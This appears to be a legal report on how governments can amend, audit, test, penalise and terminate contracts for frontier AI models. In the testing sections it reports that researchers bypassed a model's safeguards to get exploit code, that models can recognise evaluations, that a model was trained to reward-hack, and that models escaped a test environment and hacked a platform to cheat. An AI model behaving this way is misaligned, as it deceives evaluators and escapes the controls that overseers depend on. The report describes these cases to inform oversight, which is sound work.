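The agency could also buy the tests through an option in the original contract, for example "one additional safety evaluation, to the agency's specification, for $150,000". The contracting officer could then order the evaluation without the supplier's further consent, even under commercial terms, because the supplier agreed to the option when it signed. It is hard to describe the evaluation broadly enough to cover a danger nobody has discovered yet, but precisely enough for the supplier to price it.

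### Promises to follow later directives

A supplier can also agree in advance to follow rules that the government has not yet written, such as the future OMB directives covered by GSA's March draft. If OMB had later directed agencies to require dangerous-capability tests, a supplier with that clause would have had to make some effort to provide them.

Courts may read such promises narrowly. In *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast v. United States* (2000), two oil companies had leased seabed off North Carolina under terms that made them subject to existing law and to certain kinds of future regulation. Congress then passed a law that delayed the government's approval of their plans. The Supreme Court held that the government had broken the leases by applying that law, because the companies had not accepted the risk of that kind of new law. The government had to return $156 million.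 A clause about future AI directives therefore needs to identify who can issue them, what they can cover and who pays.

The FAR overhaul removed a general promise by suppliers that might have helped a little. The EPA's 2021 version of the commercial clause, like the older FAR text, requires suppliers to comply with all executive orders, rules and regulations that apply to their performance. The overhauled clause in the Department of Energy document has no such paragraph. Laws that apply directly to a company still bind it, but executive orders on procurement usually instruct agencies, which must then put those instructions into contracts.

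These promises are also risky for safety. A supplier that has agreed to follow future directives on AI would have to follow a directive to remove a safeguard, unless the clause made an exception.

### Clauses that courts add

US courts occasionally treat a clause as part of a contract even though the agency left it out. This rule comes from *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963). The Army had hired a company to build housing at Fort Polk in Louisiana, then closed the base and cancelled the project. The contract had no termination for convenience clause, so the builder claimed the profit it would have made. The Court of Claims held that the clause applied anyway because procurement regulations required it, so the builder could not recover that profit.

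Under the Christian doctrine, a court can read a missing clause into a contract if regulations required the clause and it expresses a significant or deeply ingrained part of procurement policy. Courts have applied the doctrine to requirements including the bonds that protect the government and subcontractors if a construction company fails to perform.

The doctrine corrects omissions at signing, so it would not help an agency that thinks of a new test a year later. It could conceivably help an agency whose contracting officer forgot to include GSA's AI clause in a contract signed after the clause became mandatory. But it would be hard to call a requirement from October 2026 deeply ingrained. A supplier could also argue that a class deviation, which GSA issued without a formal rulemaking, lacks the legal force of the regulation in *Christian*. Courts have generally not extended the doctrine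 to subcontracts, so it generally would not reach a developer that supplies its model through an integrator.

### France, the EU and Britain

A French ministry would find it easiest to change the terms in the example, because it wouldn't need the supplier's consent. In a leading 1910 case, the authorities had ordered a Marseille tram company to run more services than its contract provided for. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld their power to do this but recognised that the company could claim compensation. The public procurement code now contains the same power, as long as the change does not upset the contract's overall balance.

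The ministry could therefore order the tests and compensate the supplier for the €400,000 they cost. But if it had bought the model from a reseller, the order would bind only the reseller.

French authorities must also respect article 72 of EU Directive 2014/24, which limits changes even when both sides want them, because a large change gives the supplier a contract its rivals never had the chance to bid for. An authority can change a contract without a new competition if, for example, a clear and precise review clause in the original contract provides for the change, the change responds to circumstances a diligent authority could not have foreseen, or the change is not substantial. A change is substantial if, among other things, it would have attracted other bidders, considerably extends the contract's scope or shifts the economic balance in the supplier's favour.

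The EU's Court of Justice applied these principles strictly to a failed IT project in *Finn Frogne* (2016). Denmark had ordered a communications system worth about 527 million kroner for its emergency services. After delays, Denmark and the supplier settled their dispute by cutting the project to a small part of that value. The court held that reducing a contract, even to settle a dispute, can be a substantial change that requires a new competition, because smaller companies might have bid for the smaller project.

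In the example, the tests add €400,000, or 4%, to a €10 million contract. Article 72 exempts small changes, but a change to a services contract must be worth less than both 10% of the contract and the threshold at which the EU's procurement rules begin to apply. That threshold is about €140,000 for central government, so the tests exceed it. The ministry would probably have to argue that the tests are not a substantial change. It would have a good case, since the service stays the same and the payment only covers the extra work, but a review clause would have been safer.

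Section 74 of the UK's Procurement Act 2023 sets similar limits, but UK departments lack the French power to impose a change. They need either a right in the contract or the supplier's agreement, and the change must fall within a permitted category. A change is substantial if it lengthens or shortens the contract by more than 10%, materially changes its scope or materially shifts the economic balance towards the supplier. Adding the tests at cost should not count as substantial. Defence bodies have an extra ground for changes that respond to developments in technology, which seems well suited to frontier AI.

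Another British ground for changing a contract covers risks that the department identified when it advertised or announced the contract but could not deal with in its terms. A department could name the discovery of a new dangerous capability as one of these risks and later add tests worth up to half the contract's value, if other conditions are met. But the department can't use this ground if the supplier's act caused the problem, so it might not cover a danger that the developer created by updating its model.

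## Audit and testing access

A supplier that has agreed to test each new version of its model for dangerous capabilities might run the tests badly, or skip them and report that all went well. To find out, the agency needs a right to examine something the supplier controls. In government contracting, "audit" can mean examining four different things, and commercial terms limit the rights to examine some of them much more than others.

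| What the government examines | Traditional US contract | Commercial terms |
|---|---|---|
| Cost records | Broad access if the price depends on costs | Mostly limited to GAO |
| The work delivered | Inspection while the work is under way | Inspection of what the supplier offers for acceptance |
| Security controls | Inspection of sites, systems and records, if the contract includes the clause | The same |
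| A model's behaviour | No dedicated standard clause | GSA's AI clause, where it applies |

### Cost records

The FAR's standard audit clause, 52.215-2, lets government auditors examine the records behind the costs a supplier claims on a cost-reimbursement contract. If an agency bought $400,000 of safety tests under such a contract, auditors could compare the bill with the supplier's payroll and computing invoices. They might discover that nobody had worked on the tests, but they would learn little about the tests' quality.

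An agency that pays a fixed price for a commercial subscription usually has no such right, because the price doesn't depend on the supplier's costs. On larger contracts, the codified commercial clauses still let the head of GAO examine records directly related to the contract for three years after final payment. But the supplier doesn't have to create records it wouldn't ordinarily keep, so a developer that logs its safety tests poorly has little to hand over. Other transaction agreements for prototypes worth more than $5 million must generally give GAO similar access.

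Auditors can identify excess profits once they have the records. In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed 47 spare parts that TransDigm, a maker of aircraft components, had sold to the military under 113 contracts. It treated any profit above 15% as excessive and found excess profit on 46 of the parts. The government had paid $26.2 million for those 46, of which $16.1 million, or about 61%, was excess.

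The contracting officers had followed the rules and judged the prices reasonable. When they asked TransDigm for cost data on 16 of the contracts, it refused for 15. The inspector general had more staff for the job and, unlike a contracting officer, could subpoena records. TransDigm refunded $16.1 million after a congressional hearing, but the refund was voluntary because its prices had broken no contract term.

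### Inspecting work and security

A traditional services contract lets the government inspect the work at any practicable time and place while the supplier is doing it, and requires the supplier to keep inspection records that the government can see. Under commercial terms, the government can test the finished service but largely relies on the supplier's own quality checks before then. For a frontier model, the government's testing would therefore not cover the months when the developer trains the model and decides which safeguards to add.

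Commercial terms weaken security audits much less. An agency buying commercial IT can include clause 52.239-1, which gives it access to the supplier's facilities, operations, records and databases to check for threats to government data. The Pentagon has further clauses for cloud services. These rights are tied to government data, however, so an inspector could examine the servers that hold an agency's prompts but might have no right to enter the separate system where the developer keeps its unreleased models.

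Agencies also rely on central security programmes. FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal use, uses assessors that the cloud company usually hires. The company describes its controls in a security plan, and the assessor checks them against the requirements. This saves each agency from repeating the work, but the assessment depends heavily on what the company puts in the plan.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

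In July 2025, Renee Dudley of ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data, including material that supported military operations. Pentagon rules allowed only Americans and other approved people to access this data, so Microsoft had US-based workers with security clearances, called "digital escorts", act on the engineers' behalf.

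An engineer in China would file a request to do a job, such as fixing a bug. An escort would take the request, meet the engineer on a video call and enter the engineer's commands into the Pentagon's system. Many escorts had much less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. One contractor advertised escort jobs starting at $18 an hour. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the escort system, told Dudley that an escort would have no idea if a script labelled as a server repair did something malicious.

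Microsoft said it had disclosed the escort arrangement to the government. In August, Dudley reported on a security plan that the company had submitted to the Pentagon's IT agency that February. The plan mentioned escorts for staff who lacked the required approval, but it did not mention China or foreign engineers. John Sherman, a former Pentagon chief information officer, said he had not known about the arrangement and probably should have.

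The Pentagon's controls missed this because they focused on who had access to the system. The records showed an American with a clearance entering each command, so an auditor who checked the logins against the list of approved staff would have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, the auditor would have had to ask who was writing the commands and whether the escorts understood them. Dudley found out largely by interviewing people who had worked on the programme.

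Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work within days of the first report. In late August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the company a formal letter of concern and required it to pay for an outside audit of the programme, including the code that the engineers in China had submitted. The Pentagon then barred cloud suppliers from using staff in adversary countries on its systems, and Congress enacted a ban that December. Dudley reported no break-in traced to the programme.

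An AI supplier could make a similarly incomplete statement about safety. It might truthfully tell an agency that a trained employee approves every change to its filters, but omit that the employee approves hundreds of AI-written changes a day and reads few of them. The agency wouldn't find this out by asking the model questions.

### The government's own tests

GSA's AI clause gives agencies a testing right that the standard FAR clauses lack. The March draft would have let the government run automated assessments of an AI system "at any time using its own benchmarks" (standard sets of test questions). The final clause keeps the right to run automated assessments, and Will quotes bias, truthfulness and safety among the subjects it covers. The accounts of the final text do not include the words "at any time" for testing, although Will quotes them for the government's right to suspend use of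 the model.

The government tests the product as its own staff use it, including any filters and special instructions, which is more useful to the agency than a demonstration on a separate copy of the model. However, the supplier's duty to help has weakened. According to Zava, the March draft said the supplier "must provide" tools for running the tests automatically, whereas the final clause requires best efforts. Zava suggests trying out the testing route during a pilot.

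GSA's March draft also let the government keep its test questions and methods secret. It classed them as government data, which suppliers could not use to train or improve their models. Running a test sends the questions through the supplier's servers, and a developer that trained on them could raise its score without making the model any safer.

Keeping a test secret becomes difficult when a model fails, because the supplier can't easily fix a fault without an explanation, and each explanation reveals part of the test. According to Crowell & Moring, the June draft required the government to give a supplier enough information to understand why it had failed to comply with the unbiased AI principles.

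Few agencies could write a good test of dangerous capabilities themselves, but they may get help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) reports that CAISI agreed in March 2026 to support testing on USAi, GSA's platform for agencies to try out AI.

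### What testing can find

Automated tests are good at finding problems that appear often. An agency can send a benefits chatbot 5,000 questions with known answers and count the errors, then resend them with only the claimant's name or sex changed to look for bias. The agency can also count how often the chatbot refuses lawful requests, and rerun all the tests after each update to see what has changed.

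Testers can also find ways around a safeguard. In 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and had it identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's account of that summer's events, *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models could produce the same results. Getting a dangerous answer from a model therefore doesn't establish how much danger it adds beyond what less capable models already pose.

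Rare failures are much harder to catch. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in every 10,000 requests of a certain kind. A test with 1,000 such requests has only about a 10% chance of producing even one dangerous answer. The agency would need to test about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing one. If the public sends the model 2 million of these requests a month, it will give about 200 dangerous answers each month.

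The agency's settings can also hide problems with the model. A benefits chatbot told to discuss only benefits may refuse every question about pathogens, while the same model answers some of them for other customers. By testing the chatbot, the agency would learn that it is safe for claimants, but very little about whether the developer is selling a model that could help someone make a weapon.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell test conversations from real ones, using 1,000 examples from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.92 for the human baseline. A good score is less reassuring if the model can recognise the test, though this ability doesn't prove that it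 will behave better during one. Agencies could reduce the risk by making their tests resemble ordinary work and sending them through ordinary accounts.

Querying a deployed model cannot show an agency how well the developer guards the model's weights, which shortcuts it took in training, or what it does with unreleased models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them an unreleased research prototype, had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. An agency running benchmarks through its ChatGPT subscription could not have tested the prototype or the environment that failed to contain it.

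### Source code, weights and trade secrets

The trade-secret exception in the June draft of GSA's clause also covered proprietary source code and model weights. Wiley, Will and Zava do not say in their accounts of the final text whether GSA kept this protection, so a supplier or contracting officer would need to check the wording in the contract.

Whether there is a trade-secret exception probably makes little difference to access to model weights. The government can run its tests by sending requests to a working product, and the existing documents that the March draft required suppliers to hand over would not normally include weights. An exception could matter more for other evidence, because a developer might use it to withhold details of its training methods, the design of its filters or the full results of its safety tests. An agency would need these documents to check the developer's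 own account.

### Queries, internals, and people

An assessor's access to a model can range from an ordinary customer's account to something close to an employee's.

| Level of access | What an assessor can do | Evidence it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send requests and read the answers | Refusals, bias, errors and some unsafe outputs |
| Internal model access | Remove outer filters, train a copy further, examine the model's internal calculations | Hidden abilities, the effect of each safeguard, some signs that the model recognises tests |
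| Documents and staff | Read training records, test logs and incident reports, and interview employees | Skipped tests, weight security, use of unreleased models |

Suppose a model refuses every question about making a pathogen. An assessor who can only query the model can't easily tell whether it can't answer or is only refusing to. An assessor with internal access can switch off the filters and train a copy not to refuse. If the copy then gives expert answers, the public's safety depends on the safeguards and on nobody stealing the weights. The assessor needs security records and interviews to learn how well the developer protects those weights.

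*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports an Anthropic experiment on how much an auditor's level of access matters. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated system that scored its answers, such as a tendency to favour recipes containing chocolate, whether or not it belonged there. Four teams tried to discover what was wrong with the model without knowing what the researchers had done. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries failed. The sample is small, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the weights from that of the training data, but an agency using GSA's testing right would have much the same access as the team that failed.

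A supplier has good reasons to resist the deeper levels of access. Each additional person with access to the weights increases the risk of theft, and an assessor who also works for a competitor could pass on valuable methods. A contract can reduce these risks by requiring the assessor to work on the developer's premises, take no copies, and give the agency conclusions but not the underlying records.

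### Access that developers have granted

Some developers now give outside assessors much more access than GSA's clause requires. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

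In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Using several organisations brings in more kinds of expertise, but all four could miss a problem that falls outside every agreed scope.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Both may see similar things, but bank examiners have legal authority to be there, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. An agency could strengthen such an arrangement by making it a contract condition, requiring the supplier to keep an independent assessor with a stated level of access and to send the agency the assessor's reports. A contracting officer could check compliance fairly easily without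 having to judge the technical findings.

Through CAISI and its predecessor, the government has had its own testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. According to Tillipman, the Wall Street Journal reported in June that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its results for the time being.

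Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, set out a further voluntary process. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"; an earlier draft had set the period at 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide whether the model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. It set a deadline of 1 August for the process, but officials had not publicly confirmed a process when Spencer Fane reviewed the matter at the end of August.

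The order gives early access to a model, whereas the embedded assessors can also learn about the company that makes it. Thirty days of testing before release might reveal a dangerous ability in time for the developer to add a safeguard, but would be much less likely to reveal that the developer's staff routinely ignore warnings from their own monitoring system.

### Does buying power make access compulsory?

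Tillipman argues that a voluntary review can become mandatory in practice because companies want to sell to the government. Congress could require participation by law, or the White House could write it into purchasing rules. An agency could also quietly give credit to bidders that had undergone the review. Companies that stayed out would start to lose contracts, and the review could later become a minimum requirement.

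The pressure to have models reviewed could also reach developers that never sign a government contract, because an integrator that must promise an agency a reviewed model will ask the developer for proof. Contracting officers have their own reason to prefer reviewed models, since none wants to have chosen a model that later causes a major cyber incident.

Federal cybersecurity rules have moved from executive policy into law or contracts before. FedRAMP began in 2011 as White House guidance, soon became a practical condition of selling cloud services to agencies, and entered federal law in 2022. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors grew out of a 2010 executive order on sensitive information, and the Pentagon began phasing it into contracts in November 2025.

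Those programmes took more than a decade to mature, which is far too slow for frontier AI, but purchasing rules can change faster. Within a year of the executive order on "unbiased" AI, the Department of Energy had a clause that treated compliance as material to winning a contract and getting paid, and applied to subcontractors at every level. GSA's retreat on the same principles shows that suppliers can still negotiate weaker requirements.

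The history of testing access supports the argument less well. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024, about a year before their 2025 deals with GSA and the Pentagon. They may have hoped for government business, but they also had other motives. Tillipman herself notes that joining a voluntary system lets companies help write its terms and argue against a mandatory one.

Anthropic made its broadest commitments to the government under a different kind of pressure, export controls. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred it from sharing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with any foreign national without a licence. The company had about 90 minutes to comply and couldn't check its users' nationalities in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The department lifted the controls almost 20 days later, after Anthropic agreed to measures that included government access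 to frontier models before release.

Losing government sales had not made Anthropic accept the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms earlier that year, although it objected to those terms much more strongly than to testing. Export controls threatened its sales to all customers and carried criminal penalties. The government's buying power probably does more to keep companies in a testing programme they have already joined than to make an unwilling company grant access. Buying power would be most persuasive to a supplier with large government sales and little to hide, whose records an agency least needs to see.

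## Withheld payment, damages and liability for false statements

An agency that catches a supplier skipping a promised safety test may still need the model, so it may prefer to keep the contract and withhold payment or seek damages. Most contract remedies of this kind let the agency pay less for poor work. If the supplier lied to get paid, the government can also sue under the False Claims Act, which allows it to recover three times its losses.

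### Ways to pay less

The simplest remedy is to withhold payment. Under commercial terms, the agency can seek a lower price if redoing faulty work would not fix the problem. A contract can also offer an extra fee for good performance, which the supplier loses if it falls short.

Agreed damages, which US lawyers call liquidated damages, fix in advance what the supplier owes for each breach or day of delay. US courts enforce them only if the sum is a reasonable forecast of the harm. An agency would struggle to justify a large sum for a supplier's failure to test whether a model helps people make pathogens, because most of the possible harm would fall on people outside the agency. British courts have been more flexible since the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015). They enforce the sum unless it is out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest in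 having the promise kept.

Cloud and software companies commonly offer service credits, which are discounts on later bills if the service is down for longer than the contract allows. These do little for safety, since a chatbot can give out weapons advice without any downtime. A buyer could negotiate credits for failed safety tests instead.

All these remedies normally shrink with the contract price. Suppose an agency may hold back 6% of a contract's value until the supplier delivers the results of its dangerous-capability tests. On the $10 million contract in the earlier example, that is $600,000, more than the $400,000 the tests would cost. But some of GSA's OneGov deals have offered AI at a nominal price. At a dollar a user, an agency with 50,000 users pays $50,000, and 6% of that is $3,000. Even if the agency withheld the full $50,000, the supplier would save money by skipping the tests.

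An agency billed by use pays each month for the requests its staff have already sent, so it has no large final payment to withhold. An agency that prepaid for the year has nothing to withhold and would have to claim a refund. Either agency could avoid the problem by pricing the tests as a separate item and paying for them only when the results arrive.

### The F-35 payments

The Pentagon has used withheld payments and performance fees on a much larger scale with the F-35, a stealth fighter built by Lockheed Martin. For about a year until July 2024, the US military refused to accept new jets because Lockheed had not finished TR-3, an upgrade to the jets' computers and sensors. The Pentagon withheld $7 million per jet during the halt, according to Defense One (2024). With about 100 jets waiting, that came to roughly $700 million.

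The Pentagon then agreed to take jets that could not yet fight and use them for training. Reuters reported that the Pentagon would hold back about $5 million on each jet until Lockheed delivered the missing combat capability. That was about 6% of the $82.5 million average price of the Air Force's version. Lockheed could earn the money back in stages by meeting criteria such as showing that the jet's weapons worked. By January 2025, Lockheed had met enough of the criteria for the Pentagon to cut the amount to about $3.8 million a jet, FlightGlobal reported.

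Lockheed's deliveries still got later. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found that all 110 jets delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days the year before. Part of the increase came from the halt itself, because jets parked for months were already late when the military took them. By May 2025, the Pentagon had accepted 174 jets that were not ready for combat. Lockheed planned to start delivering combat-capable jets with the upgrade in 2026, three years behind schedule.

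The on-time fees were even less effective. One contract let Lockheed earn part of its fee for jets delivered up to 60 days late. When officials realised that Lockheed would miss most of the fee on a later contract, they changed the terms and offered the money for other work. They redirected more than $100 million to software laboratories, and more than $100 million to repairs, upgrade hardware and test equipment. GAO pointed out that keeping the unearned fee would have saved taxpayers millions.

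The engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, lost more than $10 million in fees over three production batches because of late engines. It still earned tens of millions overall, mostly because the same contracts rewarded it for passing quality tests and assembling engines quickly. Its average delay grew from 68 days in 2023 to 155 days in 2024.

The withheld payments may have helped get parts of the upgrade finished, since Lockheed met some of the criteria and got money back for doing so. Lockheed also had other reasons to finish, so the record doesn't show how much difference the money made. The Pentagon cleared the backlog of parked jets mainly by lowering its standard for accepting them, because officials thought it too risky to leave more than 100 jets at a contractor's facilities. An agency whose staff use a model every day would face similar pressure to accept an update that had failed a safety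 test.

### How the False Claims Act works

Congress passed the False Claims Act during the Civil War to deal with fraudulent military suppliers. To win a case, the government must generally prove three things about the supplier's conduct.

1. **The supplier made a false claim for payment, or a false statement that supported one.** The U.S. Code's *False claims* also covers anyone who "causes" another company to submit a false claim. If a developer gives an integrator a fake test certificate and the integrator unknowingly uses it to bill an agency, the developer can be liable even though it has no contract with the government. The law applies to requests for money "whether under a contract or otherwise", so it reaches other transaction agreements too.
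2. **The supplier knew the claim or statement was false.** Deliberately avoiding the truth or recklessly disregarding it also counts as knowledge, and the government doesn't have to prove that the supplier intended to defraud it. An honest mistake is not enough.
3. **The falsehood was material.** It must have been capable of influencing the government's decision to pay.

A supplier that loses must pay three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for each false claim, set by statute at $5,000 to $10,000 before adjustment for inflation. A court can reduce the damages multiple from three to two if the supplier cooperates fully and reports everything it knows within 30 days of learning about the violation, before any case has begun and without knowing of an investigation.

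Private citizens who know about a fraud can sue on the government's behalf. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. A successful whistleblower receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered, according to the law firm Whistleblower Law Collaborative.

### Escobar and the guards who couldn't shoot

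In 2016 the Supreme Court considered whether a supplier can commit fraud by leaving something out of a bill. A teenager had died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic where many staff lacked the required licences or supervision. The clinic billed Medicaid, the public health programme, using codes for particular treatments and job titles, which implied that qualified people had done the work.

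The US Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that a supplier can be liable if it claims payment without disclosing that it broke a material requirement. SCOTUSblog's *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* summarises the two conditions: the claim must make specific representations about the goods or services, and the omission must make those representations misleading. The contract does not have to label the requirement a condition of payment.

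The court also made materiality hard to prove. A minor breach doesn't qualify. If the government pays a claim in full despite actually knowing that a requirement was violated, the court said, this is "very strong evidence" that the requirement was not material (quoted in Akin Gump's *Summary and Significance of the Supreme Court’s Decision in Escobar*).

The False Claims Act's rules on implied certification are awkward for AI that agencies pay for by use, because a typical invoice might list only the number of requests and the price. Healthcare Law Insights' *New standard of proof for implied certification liability under FCA* (2016) read the Supreme Court's *Escobar* decision to mean that an invoice with no statement about quality can't imply a false certification. The Court did not go that far, and a federal appeals court later took a broader view in a case about Triple Canopy, a security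 company.

Triple Canopy supplied guards for an air base in Iraq under a contract that required them to pass a shooting test. According to the government, many of them failed and the company falsified their scorecards. The company billed for the guards without mentioning marksmanship. The appeals court let the case proceed in 2017, reasoning that anyone reading a bill for guards would assume they could shoot. This reasoning is harder to apply to a bill for an AI model, because no one would assume from it that the developer had run a particular pathogen test. An agency can remove the doubt by requiring a signed statement about the test with each invoice.

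### What companies have paid over cybersecurity

Since 2022 the Justice Department has used the False Claims Act against contractors that broke cybersecurity promises. These resemble AI safety promises in that the buyer can rarely see whether the supplier keeps them.

The closest parallel to a false safety certificate is the case of MORSECORP, a defence contractor that paid $4.6 million in 2025. Its contracts required a set of security controls, and in January 2021 it reported a score of 104 for them to the Pentagon, on a scale from -203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told MORSECORP that its real score was -142. The company didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. MORSECORP admitted these facts, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*. The whistleblower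 in the case received $851,000.

Illumina sold gene-sequencing machines to federal agencies, and the government alleged that it had falsely claimed the machines' software met recognised security standards while failing to build security into the design. The company settled for $9.8 million without a determination of liability, and a former director who had reported the company received $1.9 million, according to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*.

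In November 2026, the aerospace company ILC agreed to pay $13 million, one of the larger settlements, without admitting liability. The government alleged that ILC had stored sensitive data in an outside company's cloud without proper safeguards and had not written required security plans. Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*, reported that the whistleblower, ILC's former director of cybersecurity, would receive $2.35 million.

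According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026), whistleblowers started most of the recent cases, and the government did not need to show that anyone had stolen data. An AI developer could likewise be liable for lying about a safety test even if its model never harmed anyone. But the government rarely litigates these cases, so courts have seldom had to decide whether a particular security promise was material. The cases are also slow. ILC settled eight years after the conduct began in 2018, and a frontier developer would have replaced its model many times in that period.

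### A skipped safety test

Suppose a supplier sends an agency ten monthly invoices of $400,000 each. Each invoice includes $40,000 for dangerous-capability tests and a signed statement that the supplier ran them. An employee then reveals that the supplier never ran any. The agency has paid $4 million, including $400,000 for the tests.

The parties would probably fight hardest over how much the government lost. The supplier would argue that the model worked and that the agency lost only the price of the tests. The government might argue that it would never have bought an untested model and should recover the whole price, but the value its staff got from the model would weaken that claim. The table assumes a penalty of $10,000 per invoice and a 20% share for the whistleblower.

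| | Loss is the price of the tests | Loss is the whole price |
|---|---|---|
| Government's loss | $400,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Tripled | $1,200,000 | $12,000,000 |
| Penalties on ten invoices | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total the supplier pays | $1,300,000 | $12,100,000 |
| Whistleblower's share | $260,000 | $2,420,000 |

If the supplier saved $400,000 by skipping the tests and expected a 25% chance of getting caught, the smaller total would not deter it, because the expected cost is only $325,000. The larger total would deter it, at about $3 million. A contract can support the larger figure by stating that the agency will not buy or use a version without the tests, as long as the agency follows that rule in practice.

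Nominal contract prices also weaken this remedy. If the agency had paid $50,000 for the year on a single invoice, even triple the full price plus a $10,000 penalty would total $160,000. The whistleblower's 20% share would be $32,000, which is little compensation for risking a career at a frontier AI company.

### Promises that are hard to break

The supplier in the example risks liability because it stated a fact that the government can disprove. If it had promised only "reasonable efforts" to test the model and then run a weak test, the government would have to prove that the efforts were unreasonable and that the supplier knew this or recklessly ignored it. That would be difficult without evidence such as an internal email calling the test useless, because experts often disagree about what a good test is. Several duties in GSA's AI clause have the same weakness. An agency that wants to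 use the Act to enforce a safety obligation should require the supplier to state which version it tested, which test it used, the date and the result.

The agency also has to react when it learns of a breach. If it discovers in March that the supplier skipped the tests and pays every invoice in full until December, the supplier can argue that the tests never mattered. An agency that can't do without the model could object in writing and withhold the price of the tests. That may be too little money to change the supplier's behaviour, but objecting and withholding it would help show that the agency cared about the tests.

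Disclosure can protect a supplier for the same reason. If a supplier gives the notice of weakened guardrails that GSA's clause requires, and the agency keeps paying in full, the agency will find it much harder to argue that later invoices were fraudulent. This gives the supplier a reason to report honestly, but the guardrails stay weakened unless the agency uses another power.

The government can also use the Act to enforce promises unrelated to safety. Law360's *DOJ's Deloitte, Lockheed DEI Deals Stress Whistleblower Role* reports that the Justice Department recently settled with Deloitte and Lockheed Martin over their diversity practices, in cases that whistleblowers had started. The "material" label in the Department of Energy's clause on "unbiased" AI helps the government show materiality under *Escobar* but doesn't prove it. A supplier whose model gave answers that officials considered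 ideological could still face a fraud investigation, although a knowing falsehood would be hard to prove because "unbiased" is vague.

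## Suspending and terminating a contract

An agency that withholds part of a payment usually keeps using the model while it disputes the bill. If the model has become dangerous, the agency may want to stop using it immediately, which GSA's AI clause allows. It can also end the contract, and a US agency can almost always do this at modest cost and without accusing the supplier of anything. If it ends the contract over a breach, it may recover money, but it has to prove the breach, and the biggest disputes of this kind have lasted for years.

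### Termination for convenience

The US government first ended contracts this way to avoid buying war supplies after the fighting stopped. In *Krygoski Construction Company, Inc. v. The United States* (1996), an appeal about the limits of the power, the Federal Circuit traced it to the Civil War. An 1863 Army rule let the official in charge of food supplies end contracts for provisions at any time. The government ended contracts in large numbers after the First World War, and by 1967 federal rules required a termination clause in most contracts, including civilian ones.

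The usual clause lets the contracting officer end all or part of a contract "when it is in the Government's interest", and courts have read this broadly. *The Government's Broad Power to Terminate Procurement Contracts* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing, lists reasons that courts and appeal boards have accepted. An agency may no longer need the work, may find that it costs too much, or may have fallen out with the supplier. An agency that stopped trusting a developer because it had loosened a safety filter could easily fit its reason into that list. So could an agency that wanted the filter removed when the developer kept refusing.

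When the government terminates a contract for convenience, it pays for finished work with a reasonable profit, some preparation costs, and the cost of winding down. It does not pay the profit the supplier expected on the rest of the contract. A few kinds of contract leave out the power to terminate for convenience. CRS gives the example of GSA's building leases, which typically let the government leave only after a fixed number of months because of conditions in the property market. A frontier developer with enough bargaining power could ask for a similar minimum term.

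### The bad-faith limit

In *Torncello v. United States* (Court of Claims, 1982), the Navy had promised a company all its orders for certain maintenance work, knowing that a rival charged less, but then gave the work to the rival. When the company sued, the Navy argued that it had in effect terminated the contract for convenience. The court rejected this defence. Some of the judges also wanted a broader rule that would let the government terminate for convenience only if circumstances had changed since it signed the contract.

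*Krygoski* rejected the broader rule. In 1985 the Army Corps of Engineers hired Krygoski, a construction company, to demolish an abandoned airfield and missile site in Michigan for $414,696. Krygoski found asbestos in the floor tiles, and the Corps estimated that removing it would add about $320,000. The contracting officer thought the change too large to make without a new competition, so the Corps ended the contract and invited new bids, and another company won. The job turned out to involve about 9,000 square feet of tile, not the 36,000 the Corps had estimated. A trial court awarded Krygoski about $1.46 million, including lost profit, but the Federal Circuit reversed because the contracting officer had a reasonable basis for ending the contract.

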